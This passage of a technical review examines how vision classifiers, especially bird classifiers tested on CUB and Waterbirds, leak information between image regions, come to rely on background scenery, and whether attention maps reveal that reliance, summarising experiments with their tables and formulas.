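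In other networks the mixing starts earlier. Ma and colleagues followed the outlier patches of DINOv2-L, the background patches with very long vectors described above, through its 24 layers. Around layers 13 to 15, these patches began to give the class token an unusually large attention weight, up to 0.40, and so took in information from it before either of the usual warning signs appeared. Their vectors became long only around layer 17, and the class token began to concentrate its own attention on them around layers 18 to 20.

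The order of events does not prove that one caused the next, so Ma and colleagues also tested for causation by capping the weight that patches could give the class token in every layer and dividing the excess among the other tokens. As they lowered the cap, the outliers shrank steadily. With a cap of zero, the outliers' average length fell from 523 to 124, and their share of the class token's attention in the last layer fell from 0.286 to 0.115. This is good evidence that the patches' attention to the class token is one cause of the outliers. It is probably not the only cause, since the same patches were still more than twice as long as other background patches, which had a length of 49.

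Patches can also exchange information directly. Ghiasi and colleagues cut the patches off from the class token in the first 11 of 12 layers, and the network still classified 78.61% of the ImageNet pictures correctly. So even if one route were blocked, the features at a beak could still carry information from the rest of the image.

### Metonymy

Aniraj and colleagues measured how much information the features at one part of a bird contain about its other parts. They call this effect metonymy, after the figure of speech that refers to something by the name of a related thing, such as "the crown" for a monarch.

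They used PDiscoFormer to divide each CUB photograph into parts, and used CUB's position labels to match these parts to seven regions of the bird: back, belly, breast, head, legs, tail and wings. They also sorted 248 of CUB's attributes by region, so that "hooked bill" belongs to the head and "forked tail" to the tail. For each part, they trained a linear classifier to predict all 248 attributes from that part's features alone, without changing the backbone.

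If features are local, the head's features should predict head attributes much better than the wing's features do. Part specificity is the size of this advantage. For an anatomical region *g*, it is:

PS_g = (average mAP on the attributes of *g* from matching parts) − (average mAP on the same attributes from all other parts)

The overall score is the average of PS_g over the seven regions. mAP is mean average precision, which has a maximum of 1. If the head's features predict head attributes with an mAP of 0.40 and the other parts' features predict them with an average mAP of 0.37, the part specificity of the head is 0.03.

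Aniraj and colleagues calculated the score twice for each backbone. For late masking, they ran the whole photograph through the network and then averaged the patch features inside each part. For early masking, they gave each part its own class token and blocked all attention between parts in every layer. The table shows the results for four backbones, with CelebA, a collection of face photographs, as a contrast.

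| Backbone | CUB, late masking | CUB, early masking | CelebA, late masking | CelebA, early masking |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| DINOv3 | 0.019 | 0.070 | 0.036 | 0.266 |
| DINOv2 | 0.032 | 0.062 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
| CLIP | 0.025 | 0.062 | 0.040 | 0.272 |
| Masked autoencoder | 0.033 | 0.040 | 0.061 | 0.241 |

With late masking, features from the relevant part of the bird predict its traits only slightly better than features from other parts. For DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, the difference is 0.019, so a classifier that receives only the wing's features predicts the shape of the bill nearly as well as one that receives the head's.

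Early masking prevents information from passing between the parts, but it raises the score only to 0.070. The score is still low because the attributes of a real bird's parts are correlated, so the wing's pixels alone support a good guess about the bill. A crow's black wing is a good clue that its head, bill and legs are black too. A distinctive wing may even identify the species, which determines most of the other attributes. In faces, by contrast, a hat gives little indication of whether its wearer is smiling, and early masking raises the score on CelebA to 0.266.

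A low part specificity alone is therefore weak evidence of leakage, because correlated plumage can also cause it. The increase from late to early masking is much better evidence, since both scores come from the same birds with the same correlations. Aniraj and colleagues describe this increase as roughly threefold on CUB and tenfold on CelebA. The CUB figure is generous, since the increase ranges from a factor of 1.2 for the masked autoencoder to 3.7 for DINOv3 across the seven backbones they tested with both kinds of masking. The autoencoder may leak less than the others, or a linear classifier may extract less from its features when the autoencoder processes parts in isolation.

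Like all tests of this kind, the study also cannot show whether a model uses the information its features contain. A linear classifier trained on wing features can show that they contain information about the bill, but a species classifier built on the same features might ignore it. To find out, a researcher has to change the other regions of the image and see whether the model's output changes.

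Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, did this for concept bottleneck models, which first predict readable attributes such as "black bill" and then predict the class from those attributes alone. One of their tests covers the region of an unrelated attribute, for example the legs, and records how much the prediction for the bill changes. Another searches for the most disruptive change to any pixels outside the bill. Many of the models responded to such changes, and some did so even when the training data contained no correlation to exploit. Correlated plumage therefore can't be the whole explanation for a lack of locality. (Research on these models also uses "concept leakage" for something different, namely information about the final class hidden in the attribute predictions.)

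### The isolation audit

*Keeping Parts Honest* (Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams, 2026) tests whether bird classifiers depend on leakage. Its isolation audit applies to any classifier that divides its decision among regions and reports how much evidence each one supplied. Half of the audit edits the pixels, and the other half changes what the network can combine.

In the first half, the researchers remove regions from the photograph by filling them with the average colour, a blurred copy or noise. They keep the outlines of the regions where they were and run the classifier again. Let e_n be the evidence the classifier reports for region *n* in the full image. Cross-part conflation measures how much this evidence changes when all the other explained regions are gone, and retained evidence measures how much of it survives when region *n* itself is gone:

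conflation = Σ_n |e_n(others removed) − e_n| / Σ_n |e_n|

retained evidence = Σ_n |e_n(n removed)| / Σ_n |e_n|

Suppose a classifier explains its answer with two parts of a gull, the head and the wing:

| Part | Evidence in the full image | Evidence when the part is alone | Evidence when the part is removed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Head | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Wing | 2 | 2.5 | 1.5 |

Removing the wing changes the head's evidence by 1, and removing the head changes the wing's by 0.5, so the conflation is (1 + 0.5) / (4 + 2) = 25%. When the researcher greys out each part in turn, the classifier still assigns 3 to the missing head and 1.5 to the missing wing, so the retained evidence is (3 + 1.5) / 6 = 75%.

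The two percentages don't have to add up to 100%, because they come from different edits and the parts can hold overlapping information. Retained evidence of 75% shows that the classifier still assigns strong evidence to the head's location after the head is removed, which is reason enough to distrust the number it assigns there when the head is present. It doesn't show that three quarters of the original evidence came from other places. The head's own pixels may have supplied most of that evidence in the full photograph, and the rest of the bird may have compensated once they were removed.

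Tomczyk and colleagues calculated both measures on 200 CUB test photographs for PDiscoFormer and four prototype classifiers: ProtoPFormer and ProtoViT, which were designed for transformers; ProtoPNet with a transformer backbone; and a more recent design by Zhu and colleagues. Depending on the classifier and the fill, conflation ranged from 8% to 52%, and between 62% and 108% of a part's evidence remained after the part was removed. The 108% was for PDiscoFormer with blurred parts, which had slightly more total evidence than the sharp ones.

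A small part of the retained evidence comes from whatever fills the removed part of the image. The researchers tested a version of their own classifier whose parts cannot exchange information. It retained 6% of the evidence when they filled the removed part with the average colour and 19% when they used a blur, which leaves a bird's colours recognisable. Even after allowing for the fill, most of the evidence that the other classifiers retain must come from outside the removed part.

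In the second half of the audit, the researchers encode each region in isolation. The region's patch tokens pass through the whole network with a class token and any registers, but without the tokens of any other patch. The classifier then combines the regions by its usual rule. If it had relied only on what each region shows, its accuracy should hold up. They also retrained the last four layers and the head under the same restriction. In the table, conflation and retained evidence refer to the average-colour fill:

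| Classifier | Normal accuracy | Regions isolated | Isolated and retrained | Conflation | Retained evidence |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| PDiscoFormer | 88.8% | 55.9% | 85.1% | 42.8% | 66.0% |
| Zhu and colleagues | 89.2% | 56.6% | 80.3% | 20.7% | 85.6% |
| ProtoPNet | 82.9% | 42.6% | 54.3% | 49.0% | 83.7% |
| ProtoPFormer | 84.0% | 35.7% | 43.1% | 33.9% | 83.7% |
| ProtoViT | 82.5% | 0.7% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 82.5% |

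PDiscoFormer's accuracy drops from 88.8% to 55.9%, and ProtoViT's from 82.5% to 0.7%, close to the 0.5% expected from random guessing among 200 species. Yet ProtoViT has the lowest conflation. Its explained regions cover only 16% of the image on average, so removing all but one of them leaves most of the image in place, and information from there can still leak into the remaining region's features. Low conflation is therefore reassuring only if the explained regions cover most of what the classifier could use.

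Tomczyk and colleagues also compared the contribution each classifier assigns to a part with the measured effect of removing that part. The rank correlation was 0.34 for PDiscoFormer and between 0.11 and 0.23 for the prototype classifiers. These maps may outline a bird's head accurately, but the contribution assigned to the head is a poor guide to the effect of removing it.

### Leakage or unfamiliar inputs

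Accuracy might also fall because these networks learned from whole photographs, and a sequence of tokens that shows only a wing is unlike anything in their training. A network might fail on it even if it had never used information from one part to judge another. Tomczyk and colleagues accept this and warn against treating the size of the drop as the share of the decision that depends on information leaked from elsewhere in the image.

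Their control experiments rule out some simpler faults in the procedure. When they treated the whole photograph as one isolated region, PDiscoFormer scored 87.7% and ProtoViT 82.5%, so the procedure alone lowers accuracy little or not at all. Blocking attention between the regions gave the same accuracy as removing the other tokens. They also merged PDiscoFormer's parts into fewer, larger regions. Accuracy was 85.5% with all the parts in one region, 82.4% with two regions, 78.0% with three and 67.4% with five. Hiding everything outside the parts therefore lowers accuracy only slightly, and most of the loss comes from separating the parts from each other. But separating them also gives the model smaller, more unusual inputs, and this experiment doesn't show how much of the loss is due to that and how much to missing information from the other parts.

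Retraining is a better test because it gives the network practice with isolated parts. PDiscoFormer lost 32.9 percentage points of accuracy when the parts were isolated and regained 29.2 after retraining, ending at 85.1%. The pixels of the separate parts evidently contain nearly everything needed to name the species, so missing information explains little of the initial loss. ProtoViT lost 81.8 points and regained only 14.7, ending at 15.4%. Most of its loss remained after retraining had made the inputs familiar, so unfamiliar inputs can't be the main cause.

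ProtoViT's small regions make the task harder. To check how much, Tomczyk and colleagues replaced them with larger parts found by their own method, each showing a substantial piece of the bird. Accuracy after retraining rose to 44.8%, still 38 points below normal. ProtoViT's original decisions must have drawn heavily on areas of the image that its explanation leaves out.

PDiscoFormer's recovery is harder to interpret. As in the retraining tests described earlier, the retrained network may use details that the original ignored, so the original could have depended on leakage for much more than the 3.7 points that retraining failed to recover. Retraining also tuned layers that PDiscoFormer's usual recipe leaves frozen. On photographs of aircraft, with a larger backbone, PDiscoFormer scored 63.4% normally and 88.1% after isolated retraining, so the extra tuning can more than make up for the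 accuracy lost to isolation. The score of 85.1% on birds shows that a classifier *could* work from isolated parts, but we can infer little from it about how the original worked.

When the researchers retrained all 12 layers of the classifier by Zhu and colleagues, its accuracy was 76.8%, compared with 80.3% when they retrained only the last four. With all 12 retrained, it fitted the training photographs almost perfectly but was less accurate on new ones. Because the experiment used only about 6,000 training photographs, it can't rule out that a network trained on isolated parts from the start would do better.

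For PDiscoFormer, the retained evidence is more informative than the drop in accuracy because measuring it changes the input much less. The researchers ran the network normally, with all its tokens present, and filled in only one part instead of cutting the bird into separate inputs. About two thirds of the evidence for a part remained when they filled it with the average colour or noise. Together with the conflation of 43%, this makes it likely that the original PDiscoFormer used leaked information, however much of the 32.9-point drop came from unfamiliar inputs.

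A last comparison avoids the problem because each network was trained under the conditions in which it was tested. Tomczyk and colleagues built two versions of their classifier, IsoPartFormer, with the same parts and prototypes. One processes the parts in isolation and the other uses ordinary attention. In 1,040 trials, they replaced one part of a bird with the same part of a bird from the runner-up species, for example giving one species of blackbird the wing of another. The evidence reported for the new part still favoured the original species in 86.3% of the trials with ordinary attention, but in only 3.1% with isolated parts. With ordinary attention, the evidence reported for the new part therefore came mostly from the original bird.

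## How bird classifiers learn to rely on the background

Leakage lets information about the scenery reach the features stored at the bird, and training can make the classifier depend on it. Training adjusts a network's parameters to lower its error on labelled photographs, so the network can learn to use any feature that lowers the error, whether it describes the bird or its surroundings. CUB has only about 30 training photographs of each species, so few are likely to show the species outside its usual habitat, where the background would be a misleading cue.

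### Why scenery can be easier to learn than the bird

A simplified version of the Waterbirds task shows how training comes to favour the background. Let y be 1 for a waterbird and 0 for a landbird, and let p be the probability of "waterbird" that the classifier computes. A feature x is +1 if it points to a waterbird and −1 if it points to a landbird. Standard training changes the feature's coefficient in proportion to

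average of (y − p) · x over the training images

At the start, p is 0.5 for every image. Each image pushes the coefficient up by 0.5 if the feature is right and down by 0.5 if it is wrong. The background is right in 95% of the images, so its average push is 0.475 − 0.025 = 0.45. Suppose the network also has a crude detector for bill shape, which is right in 80% of the images. Its average push is 0.40 − 0.10 = 0.30, so the coefficient for the background grows faster.

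Learning the background then slows learning about the bill. Once the classifier assigns a probability of 0.95 to the class that matches the background, the error is small on most images and remains large only on the 5% with mismatched backgrounds. The gradient for the bill's coefficient therefore shrinks from 0.30 to about 0.06.

Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, argue that three things determine how much harm such a shortcut does: how often the cue goes with the class, how easily the network can learn the cue, and how hard the intended task is. To measure the combined effect, they train the same network twice, once normally and once with extra weight on images from rare groups. They then compare how well the two versions predict the labels of the worst test group:

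K = log [ P(labels | reweighted network) / P(labels | standard network) ]

A high K means that the shortcut makes the task much harder for the standard network. K was 1.32 for Waterbirds. It rose when Bell and colleagues strengthened the link between bird and background or added noise to the birds. It fell when they added noise to the backgrounds or replaced them with plain grey. How much a network relies on the background therefore depends on both how hard the bird is to recognise and how reliably the background predicts the bird.

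### How closely networks follow the background

In the Waterbirds training set, a land background predicts the type of bird much more reliably than a water background does. Of the 3,554 training images with a land background, only 56 show waterbirds, so the odds of a landbird are 62 to 1. Of the 1,241 images with a water background, 184 show landbirds, so the odds of a waterbird are 5.7 to 1. Each background multiplies the odds of the matching type of bird by about 19, but landbirds are 3.3 times as common overall, which raises the odds of a landbird on land and lowers the odds of a waterbird on water. A classifier that has learned these frequencies needs very strong evidence from the bird itself to recognise a waterbird on land.

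Sagawa and colleagues trained ResNet-50, a common convolutional network, in several ways. The table also includes the rule that classifies by the background alone:

| Classifier | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|
| Background rule | 95% | 0% |
| ResNet-50, one pass through the training images | 93.8% | 6.7% |
| ResNet-50, strong penalty on large parameters | 95.7% | 21.3% |
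| ResNet-50, 300 passes | 97.3% | 60.0% |
| ResNet-50, settings tuned on the validation set | 97.0% | 63.7% |

After one pass through the training data, the network behaves almost exactly like the background rule. The larger number of landbirds can't explain this, because a classifier that always predicted "landbird" would average only 77% accuracy. This early reliance on the background fits the simplified calculation, in which the background's coefficient grows first.

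After 300 passes over the training images, the network labelled all of them correctly, including the 56 waterbirds on land, but it got only 60% of the worst test group right. It had probably fitted many of the 56 by details found only in those pictures. If the worst group was waterbirds on land, as is likely, the average accuracy of 97.3% implies that the network recognised at least 90% of the waterbirds on water. Accuracy on the two groups of waterbirds would then differ by at least 30 percentage points, so most of the failure must come from the background and not from a general tendency to answer "landbird".

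Worst-group accuracy depends heavily on the few mismatched training images. *AIM* describes a harder version of Waterbirds in which every training image has the matching background. In its experiments, the worst-group accuracy of ConvNeXt-tiny, a more recent convolutional network, was 81.6% with the usual 5% of mismatched images and 39.6% without them. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) reports a drop from 73.9% to 18.7% for a larger ConvNeXt pretrained with CLIP. Without mismatched images, the training labels fit the backgrounds as well as they fit the birds. Both networks, when trained this way, usually classified images in their worst group by background.

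### What pretraining changes

Pretraining can make the bird easier to learn. Aniraj and colleagues, in their 2025 paper, list these worst-group accuracies on the usual version of Waterbirds:

| Network | Pretraining | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---:|
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet labels | 63.7% |
| ViT-B | ImageNet labels | 80.7% |
| ViT-B, backbone frozen | DINOv2, no labels | 88.5% |
| ViT-B, backbone fine-tuned | DINOv2, no labels | 95.8% |

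The three ViT-B classifiers have similar architectures, so the difference between 80.7% and 95.8% is mostly due to pretraining. DINOv2 uses a different method from ordinary ImageNet training and many more pictures, and the comparison can't separate the effects of these two changes.

Model size also matters. In *A^2* (2026), a study of how well transformers locate objects, worst-group accuracy with DINOv2 rose from 72.7% for the smallest model to 84.0%, 89.3% and 92.8% for the three larger ones. The smallest model scored about the same as the ResNet-50 in the same comparison (72.6%). Its accuracy rose to 81.6% with images of 518 by 518 pixels, presumably because they showed more of the bird's detail.

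These results fit the simplified calculation. If pretraining supplies a bird detector that is correct on 99% of the training images, its initial push is 0.49, which is larger than the background's 0.45. In the version of Waterbirds without exceptions, the background's push is 0.50, which no bird detector can exceed.

But DINOv2 does not make classifiers ignore scenery in general. ImageNet-9 tests this with nine broad classes of object. In one set of test pictures, each object has a background taken from another picture of its own class, and in a second set the background comes from a random class. The difference in accuracy measures how much the classifier gains from a suitable background:

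background gap = accuracy with same-class backgrounds − accuracy with random backgrounds

Aniraj and colleagues report that the DINOv2 ViT-B scored 93.1% with same-class backgrounds and 87.1% with random ones, a gap of 6.0 points. The gap was 5.3 points for a larger DINOv2 model and 4.6 points for a ViT-B trained on ImageNet labels. They conclude that pretraining like DINOv2's does not by itself protect a classifier against changes of background.

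The most likely explanation for the contrast is that DINOv2's features describe both the object and the scene in detail, and later training determines which the classifier uses. Waterbirds includes 240 training images of birds on the "wrong" background, such as waterbirds on land, and a network with good bird features can learn a lot from them. ImageNet has no deliberate set of exceptions like this, so training on it does less to discourage the classifier from using the scene.

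Fine-tuning on CUB supports this explanation. When Aniraj and colleagues fine-tuned DINOv2 on ordinary CUB photographs instead of freezing it, accuracy on similar photographs rose from 89.2% to 91.6%, but accuracy on Waterbird200 fell from 76.6% to 68.4%. Fine-tuning the same kind of backbone on Waterbirds had raised worst-group accuracy, but the two training sets differ in how useful the background is as a cue.

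Differences between the tests may also partly explain the contrast. Worst-group accuracy rises whenever a network gets better at recognising birds, even if it still uses the background, whereas the gap compares two scores from the same network. Bell and colleagues also found that backgrounds caused little difficulty in their version of ImageNet-9. The standard deviation of accuracy across groups was 0.65 points, compared with 12.65 for Waterbirds, and K was about zero.

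### Separating the bird from the scene

Swapping the background shows whether the scene changes the classifier's prediction while the bird is present. Showing the classifier the scene alone tests whether the scenery is *sufficient* to predict the class. Background-only pictures cannot replace the swap, because a network might classify many empty scenes correctly even if its predictions don't depend on the scenery when a bird is present.

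TravelingBirds, another dataset built from CUB, extends the swap to all 200 species. The background strongly correlates with the species in the training pictures but not in the test pictures. The ConvNeXt-tiny in *AIM* scored 59.5% on the test pictures, compared with roughly 86% on ordinary CUB photographs. That is still far above chance for 200 species, so the network had learned a great deal about the birds as well as the background shortcut.

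*A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity* used noise instead of new backgrounds, which leaves the scene in place but makes it harder to recognise. The researchers added random noise either to the object or to everything else, at seven strengths, in photographs of ten classes including birds. They summarised the results as relative foreground sensitivity:

RFS = (a_bg − a_fg) / (2 · min(ā, 1 − ā))

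Here a_bg is accuracy with a noisy background, a_fg is accuracy with a noisy object, and ā is their average. If a classifier scores 80% with noisy backgrounds and 60% with noisy objects, RFS is 0.2 / 0.6 = 0.33. A negative RFS means that noise in the background lowers accuracy more than noise in the object does.

Noise on the object usually harmed recognition more than noise on the background, but for many pictures of birds and ships, several networks did worse when the noise was on the background. Birds often fill only a small part of a photograph, so background noise covers more pixels, but the results were similar when the researchers adjusted the noise for the size of the region.

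To find out what the networks were using, the researchers looked at pictures in which Grad-CAM highlighted the background more than the object. For birds, it highlighted twigs, branches and feeders, and the networks mislabeled some pictures that had these features but no bird. The feeders show that a background shortcut can reflect where people tend to photograph birds as much as where birds live.

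Training affected the results more than architecture alone. Vision transformers pretrained on a large labelled collection depended mainly on the object in every class, while transformers of similar design trained on a smaller collection with heavily altered images often depended more on the background. Among convolutional networks, those trained to resist deliberately misleading noise had the lowest foreground sensitivity. Replacing the whole background with grey reduced accuracy most in these networks and in some trained without labels, while transformers did well. A transformer can therefore use the background when it is present and still recognise many objects without it.

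### CLIP and models like it

CLIP can label a bird without any training on Waterbirds, by comparing the picture with a phrase for each class, but it still does poorly on mismatched pictures. *Refining Skewed Perceptions in Vision-Language Contrastive Models through Visual Representations* (2024) reports an average accuracy of 90.4% and a worst-group accuracy of 35.7% for a CLIP transformer, and 92.9% and 36.1% for a CLIP ResNet. Neither network had trained on Waterbirds, so their dependence on the background must come from the captioned pictures used in pretraining, and perhaps partly from the word "waterbird", which contains "water".

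The researchers also used a projection to remove the direction of each picture's own background from CLIP's features. Worst-group accuracy rose to 55.5% for the transformer and 75.2% for the ResNet, while average accuracy fell by a few points. This is good evidence that the background caused many of the mistakes, though the transformer's worst-group accuracy was still low.

Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, warn against blaming the background for every loss of accuracy. They group similar patches of a picture, block all attention to one group at a time in every layer, and measure how much the match between picture and phrase weakens. In one photograph, CLIP correctly identified a water ouzel, a bird that feeds in streams. This would count as a success if only accuracy were measured, even though the water mattered more than the bird.

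Agarwal and colleagues applied the method to CounterAnimals, a collection of animal photographs split into an easy set and a hard set, which is meant to have less typical backgrounds. CLIP mislabelled 32.1% of the easy pictures and 46.6% of the hard ones. Yet they attributed a similar share of the mistakes in each set to the background, 6.2% in the easy set and 7.3% in the hard set. Confusion between similar animals was far more common.

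They then used an image-editing model to place objects from 33 ImageNet classes in 20 kinds of scene. CLIP's accuracy fell by 23.8 points on average, but it hardly changed for some classes and fell by more than 50 points for others. The share of mistakes they attribute to the background rose to 15.6%. Making the object smaller roughly doubled this share for many of the 18 models they tested. For one ViT-B/16, the share rose from 14.2% to 30.5% as accuracy fell from 55.7% to 27.2%. Larger models were more accurate, but the share of their mistakes attributed to the background was not consistently smaller.

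These shares probably understate the effect of the background. Agarwal and colleagues attribute a mistake to the background if the regions supporting the *wrong* answer lie mostly there. Suppose a classifier needs the sea to distinguish a gull from a similar bird. Without the sea, it may choose the similar bird because of the plumage, and the method would attribute the mistake to the gull's own features, although the missing sea caused it. However, image editing can introduce other flaws, so some of the 23.8 points may not be due to the new background.

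### When habitat is good evidence

Human birdwatchers use habitat too. A small brown bird in a marsh is more likely to be a marsh species, which is useful evidence when the view is poor. A classifier that uses the background is therefore not always making a mistake.

Suppose a bird's plumage favours song sparrow over swamp sparrow by 2 to 1, and the photograph shows reeds. In the training photographs, reeds appear behind 45% of swamp sparrows and 5% of song sparrows, which favours swamp sparrow by 9 to 1. If the species are equally common and the two kinds of evidence are independent, the combined odds are 9/2 = 4.5 to 1 for swamp sparrow, a probability of 82%. Where these frequencies hold, "swamp sparrow" is the better answer, and removing the background would make the classifier less accurate. *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity* cites Khani and Liang, who similarly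 found that removing spurious features can reduce accuracy and harm some groups more than others.

If someone uses the classifier at a lake where both sparrows visit the reeds equally often, the reeds no longer favour either species, and the probability of swamp sparrow is only 33%. A classifier that still applies the 9-to-1 ratio from its training photographs will give the wrong answer with high confidence. The same happens if the link between species and background came from photographers, for example because they photographed one species mainly at feeders, and does not hold where the classifier is used.

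Average accuracy can also be the wrong goal. An ecologist may especially want to record a bird far outside its normal habitat, which a classifier that relies on habitat is most likely to miss. Even where habitat is good evidence, a user can't judge from an attention map that shows only the bird whether that evidence applies locally.

### The limits of Waterbirds

The Waterbirds test set deliberately makes the background useless for identifying the bird, so any dependence on the background counts as error. This is reasonable for detecting a shortcut, but a poor guide to how often the shortcut would cause mistakes in the field. Pasting a bird into a new scene can also leave unnatural edges or mismatched lighting, either of which could affect a classifier.

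The task also has only two classes, so it leaves out most of what makes birds hard to identify. A network can separate gulls from woodpeckers by their rough shape, without using details such as the stripe above a sparrow's eye. The fall to 68.4% on Waterbird200 shows that a DINOv2 backbone can still have serious trouble with new backgrounds when it must name the species, even though it scores 95.8% on Waterbirds.

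A score of 95.8% also leaves little room to compare methods. The hardest test group, waterbirds on land, contains 642 pictures, so this score corresponds to about 27 mistakes. Sampling error alone gives a 95% margin of about 1.6 points either way. *A^2* reports that cropping pictures to the centre raised the largest DINOv2 model's score from 92.8% to 94.9%, so a two-point gain from another method may come mostly from enlarging the bird.

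Scores from different papers are also hard to compare because the worst-group accuracy of the same ResNet-50 ranges from 6.7% to 72.6%, depending on the training recipe. Sagawa and colleagues gave their validation set equal numbers of matched and mismatched pictures within each class, which helps researchers choose settings that work on the rare groups. They acknowledge that tuning would be harder with a validation set as skewed as the training data, which is what most people would have in practice.

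Bell and colleagues nevertheless found Waterbirds to be one of the more valid tests of its kind. It reveals large differences between groups, and it tends to rank methods in a similar order to datasets with a similar K. They also built Citybirds, which puts the birds in front of urban and rural scenes and has the same K as Waterbirds, 1.32. But in the published results they compared, the best method on Waterbirds was the second-worst on NICO++, which shows objects in varied settings and has a much lower K. A method that does well on Waterbirds may therefore do badly where the background is a weaker cue or the objects are harder to recognise.

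## Whether attention maps reveal reliance on the background

An attention map can fall mainly on the bird or mainly on the background, and a prediction can depend mainly on either. This gives four cases:

| | Prediction depends on the bird | Prediction depends on the background |
|---|---|---|
| Map falls on the bird | Correct map | Hidden shortcut |
| Map falls on the background | False alarm | Visible shortcut |

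Most real classifiers use both the bird and the background, so most pictures fall between these cases. The two kinds of mismatch have different causes and consequences. An engineer who believes a false alarm wastes time looking for a shortcut that isn't there. If the engineer misses a hidden shortcut, they may release a classifier that fails in a new habitat.

Even the simplest attention classifier can rely on the background without the map showing it, if a background region has a small weight but strong evidence. In the earlier gull example, the water had the smallest weight but contributed as much as the wing. Information about the scenery can also leak into the features stored at the bird, so that a large weight on the bird multiplies evidence about the sea. Leakage between parts of the bird, which Aniraj and colleagues measured, does not hide reliance on the background. In a vision transformer,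 information about the scene can also reach the answer through the class token or registers, which do not appear on the map.

False alarms arise when the features stored at the background hold information about the bird. Karjauv (2026), in *Rethinking Global Average Pooling*, measured how common this is in ImageNet classifiers that take a plain average of their region features. Applying the classification head to a single cell of the feature grid gives a prediction for that cell. Karjauv counted the pictures in which at least one cell outside the box around the object predicted the correct class, then hid the object and counted again:

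| Network | Self-attention | Object visible | Object hidden |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| ResNet-50 | No | 34.5% | 28.7% |
| EfficientNet | No | 55.3% | 24.6% |
| ConvNeXt | No | 55.2% | 34.7% |
| Swin | Yes | 89.2% | 35.8% |
| MaxViT | Yes | 90.3% | 37.9% |

In the two networks with self-attention, at least one background cell predicted the right class in about nine out of ten pictures, but in fewer than four out of ten once the object was hidden. Much of the evidence at those cells must therefore have come from the object. A map of each cell's contribution could highlight the scenery even though the prediction depended on the object. In ResNet-50, hiding the object made little difference, so the correct background cells were probably responding to the scenery. The measure is generous because it requires only one correct cell, and the hole left by the hidden object may also affect the predictions.

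### A map that covers only the bird

In 2023, Aniraj and colleagues tested whether a classifier can still depend on the background when its map covers only the bird. They trained a segmentation network on the CUB masks to separate birds from backgrounds. The network's outlines closely matched the birds' true outlines. The Dice score, which is twice the shared area divided by the sum of the two areas, was 96% on CUB photographs and 92% on the Waterbirds composites.

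They used these outlines for early and late masking:

early masking: z = g(h(x ⊙ m))

late masking: z = g(h(x) ⊙ m′)

Here x is the image, h the backbone, g the classification head and z the logits. The mask m is 1 on the bird and 0 elsewhere, and m′ is m downsampled to the size of the feature grid. Late masking acts like an attention map that gives equal weight to every patch on the bird and zero weight to every background patch.

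The researchers trained classifiers on CUB with each kind of masking and with none, and tested them on CUB and Waterbird200. Each masked classifier used the same masking in training and testing. In the frozen versions, they trained only the head:

| Backbone and masking | CUB, frozen | Waterbird200, frozen | CUB, fine-tuned | Waterbird200, fine-tuned |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ViT-B, none | 89.2% | 76.6% | 89.4% | 68.4% |
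| ViT-B, late | 88.6% | 76.6% | 90.7% | 74.8% |
| ViT-B, early | 90.1% | 86.9% | 91.4% | 88.8% |
| ConvNeXt-B, none | 88.0% | 66.0% | 89.6% | 76.2% |
| ConvNeXt-B, late | 87.7% | 78.0% | 88.8% | 78.4% |
| ConvNeXt-B, early | 85.7% | 80.1% | 90.3% | 87.0% |

The fine-tuned ViT-B with late masking scored 90.7% on CUB and 74.8% on Waterbird200, a loss of 16 points on the new backgrounds even though its last layer gave them no weight. The loss was 21 points without masking and only 2.6 with early masking. Slightly worse outlines on the composites are a more likely cause of the 2.6-point loss than the new backgrounds, because early masking removes nearly all of the background. The best explanation for the other 13 or so points lost with late masking is that information about the background had spread to other tokens before the masking.

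But not all of that information need have reached the bird patches. The head in this experiment received the class token as well as the average of the patch tokens. The class token has no location, so the mask cannot remove what it has already gathered from the scene. Aniraj and colleagues also trained fine-tuned versions with only one of these inputs, and obtained these accuracies on Waterbird200:

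| Input to the head | No masking | Late masking | Early masking |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Class token | 71.4% | 80.5% | 88.6% |
| Average of patch tokens | 67.7% | 84.5% | 89.2% |
| Both | 68.4% | 74.8% | 88.8% |

With patch tokens alone, late masking achieved 78% of early masking's improvement, compared with 31% when the head used both inputs. Leakage into the bird patches therefore explains less of the problem than the score of 74.8% suggests. It isn't clear why the combination did worse under late masking than either input alone. Still, a user who saw only the combined classifier's patch weights would see a map confined to the bird, with no sign that the classifier still depended on the background.

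### Why late masking helped one frozen network and not the other

The frozen ViT-B scored 76.55% on Waterbird200 both with and without late masking. The frozen ConvNeXt-B, a convolutional network of similar size, improved from 66.0% to 78.0% with late masking. Aniraj and colleagues attribute the difference to the more local features of convolutional networks, which mean that zeroing the background cells removes much of the information from the background.

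Their other results suggest that this is only part of the explanation. When the head of the frozen ViT-B received only patch tokens, late masking raised its accuracy on Waterbird200 from 24.7% to 71.6%. Its accuracy on ordinary CUB photographs also rose, from 62.2% to 84.2%, so part of the gain came from no longer diluting the bird's features with those of the background. Even so, masking can help a frozen transformer a great deal. The class token, which ConvNeXt doesn't have, probably accounts for much of the contrast.

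The convolutional network's advantage also shrank with fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, late masking improved ConvNeXt-B by only 2.2 points, to 78.4%, while early masking brought it to 87.0%. Evidently, a convolutional network's features at the bird's location can also contain information about the background.

To find out where this happens, Aniraj and colleagues applied the mask at different depths. The smallest ConvNeXt scored 77.2% on Waterbird200 with masking after its last stage, 81.2% one stage earlier and 88.0% at the input. The largest scored 79.4%, 79.7% and 88.2%. Most of the harmful mixing in the large network must have happened before the last stage, so even a correct map drawn from either of the last two stages would have come after most of that mixing.

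### Attention that selects but does not exclude

SEG-MIL-CBM, the classifier by Eisenberg and colleagues, prevents leakage between segments by encoding each one separately. If the segmentation software has separated the bird from the scenery, the classifier can only use the scenery by giving weight to a background segment. Its results on Waterbirds therefore show how well attention can leave out the background when the features are clean:

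| Version | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|
| Segments with learned attention | 85.4% | 71.3% |
| Segments with equal weights | 82.1% | 66.5% |
| Whole picture as one region | 85.1% | 68.7% |

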